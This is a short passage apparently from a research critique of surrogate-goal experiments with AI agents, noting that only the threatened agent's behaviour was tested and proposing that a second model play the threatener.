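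No test included a threatener who could choose between the two threats. A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes he has it and threatens that goal instead of his original one, but the experiments measured only Bob's behavior. Researchers could have a second model play Alice, show it how Bob's agent works, and record which threat it makes and how much it demands.
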